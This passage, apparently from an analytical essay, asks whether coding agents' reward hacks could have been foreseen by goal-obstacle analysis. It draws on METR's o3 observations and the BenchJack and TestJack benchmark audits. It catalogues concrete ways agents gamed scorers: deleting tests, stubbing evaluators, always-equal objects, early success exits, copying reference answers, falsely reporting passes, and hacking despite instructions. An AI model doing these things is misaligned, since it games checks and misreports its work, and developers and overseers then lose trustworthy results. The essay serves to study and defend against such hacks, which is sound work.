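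This is weak evidence of foresight, because the goals and the failures came from the same document. An inquiry into a failure discusses the goals that failed, so an analyst who reads it will refine those goals in more detail than a designer who doesn't know where the system will fail. The meeting-scheduler result mentioned earlier has a similar limitation. Van Lamsweerde and Letier are also cautious, writing that handling the obstacles during design would "hopefully" have made the failures impossible.

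The case better shows how much work the derivation took. For some goals, van Lamsweerde and Letier only had to negate the goal to find an obstacle. The software relied on accurate ambulance locations, so one obstacle was that the locations were inaccurate. They couldn't say why the locations might be inaccurate without knowing more about the device that tracked the ambulances, but they could choose a resolution without knowing the cause. Similarly, a developer can decide to block an agent's access to the test report without knowing how the agent might alter it.

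van Lamsweerde and Letier also found that several obstacles in combination had made the 1992 failures worse. A list of separate obstacles doesn't reveal which combinations are dangerous. This is a real gap in what an analyst could have foreseen, and it matters for coding agents because several minor weaknesses in a harness can add up to a complete bypass.

### How completely do analysts find threats?

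A better test would give analysts a system with known weaknesses and count how many they find. Security researchers have run similar studies with STRIDE, a Microsoft technique that prompts analysts to consider six types of threat, such as tampering and denial of service. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE and measured how many valid threats they found per hour and how correct their results were.

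Such studies commonly measure precision, the share of reported threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that the analysts report. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reviews earlier work using both measures. Recall is the better measure of foresight, but an analyst can raise it by listing everything imaginable, so it means little unless precision is also considered.

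The number of threats an analysis finds can also be a poor guide to its quality. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared eSTRIDE with another approach in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either approach, but those who used eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results, which suggests that a good procedure can help even non-experts.

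We cannot directly infer how well obstacle analysis would do from STRIDE's precision or recall, because STRIDE starts from types of threat and obstacle analysis starts from goals.

### Evaluators who expected cheating

METR's staff had tried to make their tasks robust to cheating, but o3 still found several ways around the scoring. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that the obstacles were easy to see.

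Testing the tasks on people beforehand was unlikely to reveal these hacks, because people hardly ever hacked a task the way the models did. Testing them on earlier agents also gave limited protection. METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more often than previous models, but had not measured this.

Before the first run, an analyst who listed everything the agent could read and change on the RE-Bench tasks would have noticed that it could see the entire scoring function and that its code ran alongside the scorer. But the analyst could notice this weakness without knowing that it would matter. Leaving a weakness in place can be sensible if almost no human participant exploits it, especially when fixing it takes engineering work and people inspect suspicious scores anyway.

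So we can learn more from METR's experience about frequency than about the kinds of obstacle. The evidence available at the end of 2024 was conflicting. Nearly all of GenProg's patches that passed the tests removed functionality, while human participants hardly ever attacked a scorer. There was no recorded evidence of where a language model would fall between them, and o3's rate later differed greatly between groups of tasks.

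### BenchJack: an audit before the agent runs

The nearest thing to a forward test is BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, May 2026). It maps how a benchmark produces its scores, looks for flaws, and tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. To count, an exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation.

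BenchJack searches for eight classes of flaw. The table matches them to the assumptions used here.

| Flaw in the benchmark | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|
| The agent and the evaluator share an environment | Faithful verdict and unchanged tests |
| The agent can reach the answers | Answer out of reach |
| The evaluator runs the agent's text or data as code | Faithful verdict |
| The agent's text can influence a language model that acts as judge | Faithful verdict |
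| The comparison of texts is too loose | Correct tests |
| The scoring logic skips a check or does not treat an error as a failure | Faithful verdict |
| The evaluator trusts results that the agent could have produced | Faithful verdict |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | None directly, but other routes become easier |

Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The questions include whether the evaluation runs outside the agent's environment and whether an agent that submits nothing can score above zero. The second check resembles the Kali experiment. Reviewers using the checklist should also ask of every input the scorer reads, "what if the agent controlled this?", which is close to the anti-goal analysis described earlier.

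BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each one. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how much damage they could do. The most common major problems were a shared environment and trust in results that the agent could influence.

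Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the patched versions. The patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had features such as strong isolation, and three rounds of auditing and patching reduced their hackable share to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

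An analyst who had foreseen only the exact method of the first exploit would have chosen a patch that failed in the next audit. On benchmarks where the agent and evaluator share a process, the lasting remedy is to separate them, and an analyst who knows only the kind of obstacle can choose it.

The audit has an important limitation as evidence of foresight, because Wang and colleagues drew the eight classes from past incidents. It is therefore unsurprising that, when they checked, the classes covered all the incidents they had reviewed. The audit tested whether knowledge of old cases helps to find flaws in other systems, not whether somebody without those cases could have found the flaws. Some of the systems weren't entirely new either, since a problem that others had reported on SWE-bench inspired the researchers' first example.

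Nobody knows how many flaws the ten benchmarks contain in total, so recall can't be calculated. Claude Code powered both the auditor and the agent that wrote the patches, and "zero" means only that this auditor found no further exploit. A working exploit also doesn't show how often an agent would use it in an ordinary run.

BenchJack also concentrates on ways to bypass the scorer. None of its eight classes closely matches the assumption that the tests are representative, which is the one special-casing usually breaks.

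### TestJack: what an analyst misses without seeing the code

*TestJack*, from October 2026, fills part of this gap. It examines code that has passed a benchmark's tests and writes new tests for requirements the code may violate. It keeps a new test only if the official solution passes it, and a second model checks that the test requires nothing beyond the task description. Of 4,487 passing submissions on five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one valid new test. This count includes honest mistakes as well as hacks.

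In one task, a compressed snapshot had to be smaller than another, and the official tests compared only their lengths. An agent's code cut off the end of the compressed data to make it short enough, which left an invalid file. An analyst could easily have predicted that testing only length would let useless files pass, but they would have had to think of that particular check among all the others in the benchmark.

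The task came from DeepSWE, whose designers wrote the tests by hand to avoid weak ones, but 43.5% of its passing submissions failed a new test. Designers can therefore know about an obstacle in general and still miss many instances of it. The figure was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which inherited its tests from real projects, but the tasks and agents differed, so the gap doesn't mean that hand-written tests are worse.

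*TestJack* also compared tests written before seeing any submissions with tests written after seeing some, on three of the benchmarks. On those three, 2,931 submissions had passed, and a full audit of each one had rejected 1,265 of them.

| Source of the new tests | Submissions rejected | Share of the full audit's rejections found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS, an earlier method that sees no submissions | 248 | 9.9% |
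| TestJack's analysis of the task, also without submissions | 345 | 13.4% |
| The same analysis, plus audits of up to three submissions per task | 1,863 | 72.4% |

The task analysis and the last method both found only slightly more of the full audit's rejections than chance would give. The results are therefore weak evidence that an analyst can foresee some failures and find most of the rest after looking at a few examples. The task analysis found 13.4% of the audit's rejections while rejecting 12% of all passing submissions, and the last method found 72.4% while rejecting 64%. Rejecting the same numbers of submissions at random would be expected to find 12% and 64% of the audit's rejections. In each row, only about half of the rejections agreed with the full audit, which itself rejected 43% of submissions.

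*TestJack* attributes the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. A test based on one submission may settle an ambiguous point in a way that counts against many others. Whatever the cause, the percentages do not cleanly measure foresight. A safer conclusion is that examining some submissions led to tests that more than five times as many submissions failed. This large gain still supports the view that specific obstacles are hard to find without seeing what agents produce.

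### Verdicts on the documented cases

The table grades the main cases from the earlier sections and lists the earliest public precedent for each among the sources discussed here. Some precedents match the case only in the kind of obstacle, and earlier ones may exist.

| Case | Assumption violated | Grade | Earliest public precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents delete or loosen tests | Unchanged tests | 1 | 2018: Lehman and colleagues describe a program that deleted the expected outputs |
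| An agent alters the test report | Faithful verdict | 1 | 2021 or earlier: Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives to tamper with rewards |
| o3 replaces the evaluator with a stub | Faithful verdict | 2: code can replace functions in a process that it shares | The same work on reward tampering |
| o3 returns an object that equals everything | Faithful verdict | 2: Python objects can define their own equality | 1995: Gaudel warns that a program's own equality function may be wrong |
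| o3 disables the wait that the timer depends on | Faithful verdict | 2: graphics processors work in the background | 2018: Lehman and colleagues describe programs that slept to avoid a limit on processor time |
| Code ends the program early with a success code | Faithful verdict | 2: the harness treats exit code 0 as success | 2015: Qi and colleagues find tests that check only the exit code |
| o3 copies the reference answer from the scorer's memory | Same behaviour | 2: Python code can inspect the functions that called it | 2018: Lehman and colleagues describe organisms that recognised test inputs |
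| Code recognises the tested inputs, as in Codex's lookup-table compiler | Representative tests | 1 | 1970: Dijkstra explains why tests cannot show that a program has no bugs |
| Features pass separately but fail together | Representative tests | 1 | The same argument by Dijkstra |
| A check inside the program approves everything | Representative tests | 1 | 2015: Qi and colleagues find patches that remove important checks |
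| Code satisfies a wrong test | Correct tests | 1 | 2015: Qi and colleagues find tests that accept wrong output |
| Agents copy the official fix | Answer out of reach | 2: a project's stored history can contain later changes | 2024: *SWE-Bench+* finds leaked solutions |
| An agent says that tests passed when they did not | None of the five; the developer accepts code without a reported pass | 1 | 2015: Qi and colleagues find reported repairs that fail their own tests |
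| o3 plans a hack despite an instruction not to | None; the case concerns how the agent responds to instructions | 3 | None in program repair or digital evolution, where the programs received no instructions |

An analyst could have derived seven of the 14 cases by negating an assumption alone, and six more by also knowing a technical fact. In the remaining case, the developer assumes that telling the agent not to hack will prevent most hacking. An analyst could have negated that assumption too, but would have had little reason to take the result seriously before METR's experiment, in which o3 still planned a hack in most runs after being told not to.

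Reasonable people could grade some cases one step higher or lower. For example, an analyst would notice that an agent might alter the test report only if they knew the agent could write to it. They can learn that from the task itself, so Grade 1 seems fair. Counting Gaudel as a precedent for o3's equality trick is also generous, because Gaudel was worried about mistakes in equality functions, not about programs that exploit them.

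Nearly all the cases that take technical knowledge to foresee involve interference with the scorer. Someone who went through the assumptions without knowing Python could have predicted special-casing and deleted tests, but would probably have missed a redefined comparison. Knowing that the submitted code ran in the same process as the scorer would have been enough to foresee most of the cases they missed. An engineer who knew this could have separated the two without listing everything the code might do in a shared process.

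### If the method can generate every obstacle, does it predict any?

One objection is that a method flexible enough to produce all of these obstacles afterwards would have produced any others equally well. The London ambulance analysis generated about four times as many entries as could be matched to the inquiry report. The objection is right about the five broad obstacles, because the set is domain-complete and so no failure could count against it.

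More specific obstacles are more informative, but they are still possibilities to check, and most of them may never occur. Van Lamsweerde and Letier accept that an analyst can end up with many obstacles and has to decide which are meaningful for the system. A long list is useful when missing a real obstacle is much worse than checking an extra entry, as is clearly the case for an ambulance service. The unmatched entries in the London comparison aren't all false alarms, either, since two bad episodes can't include everything that might go wrong.

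A developer can also use the method to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Before the agent runs, the analyst would list specific obstacles, rank them, and attach a countermeasure to each. A later hack would count as foreseen only if a listed countermeasure would have stopped it. An independent auditor would try to exploit every listed weakness to find out how many were real. Comparing the results with those of a second group of analysts, given the same time but no method, would show whether the method had helped. Nobody appears to have run such a test for coding agents.

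Even the broad set supports conditional predictions. Suppose a team restores the original tests, compares the results outside the submitted code's process, and accepts code only after a reported pass. If these measures work, the team can accept wrong code only if the code behaves differently in use than under test, the tests are unrepresentative, or a test is wrong. A single accepted program with a falsified verdict would show that the team had not secured its harness.
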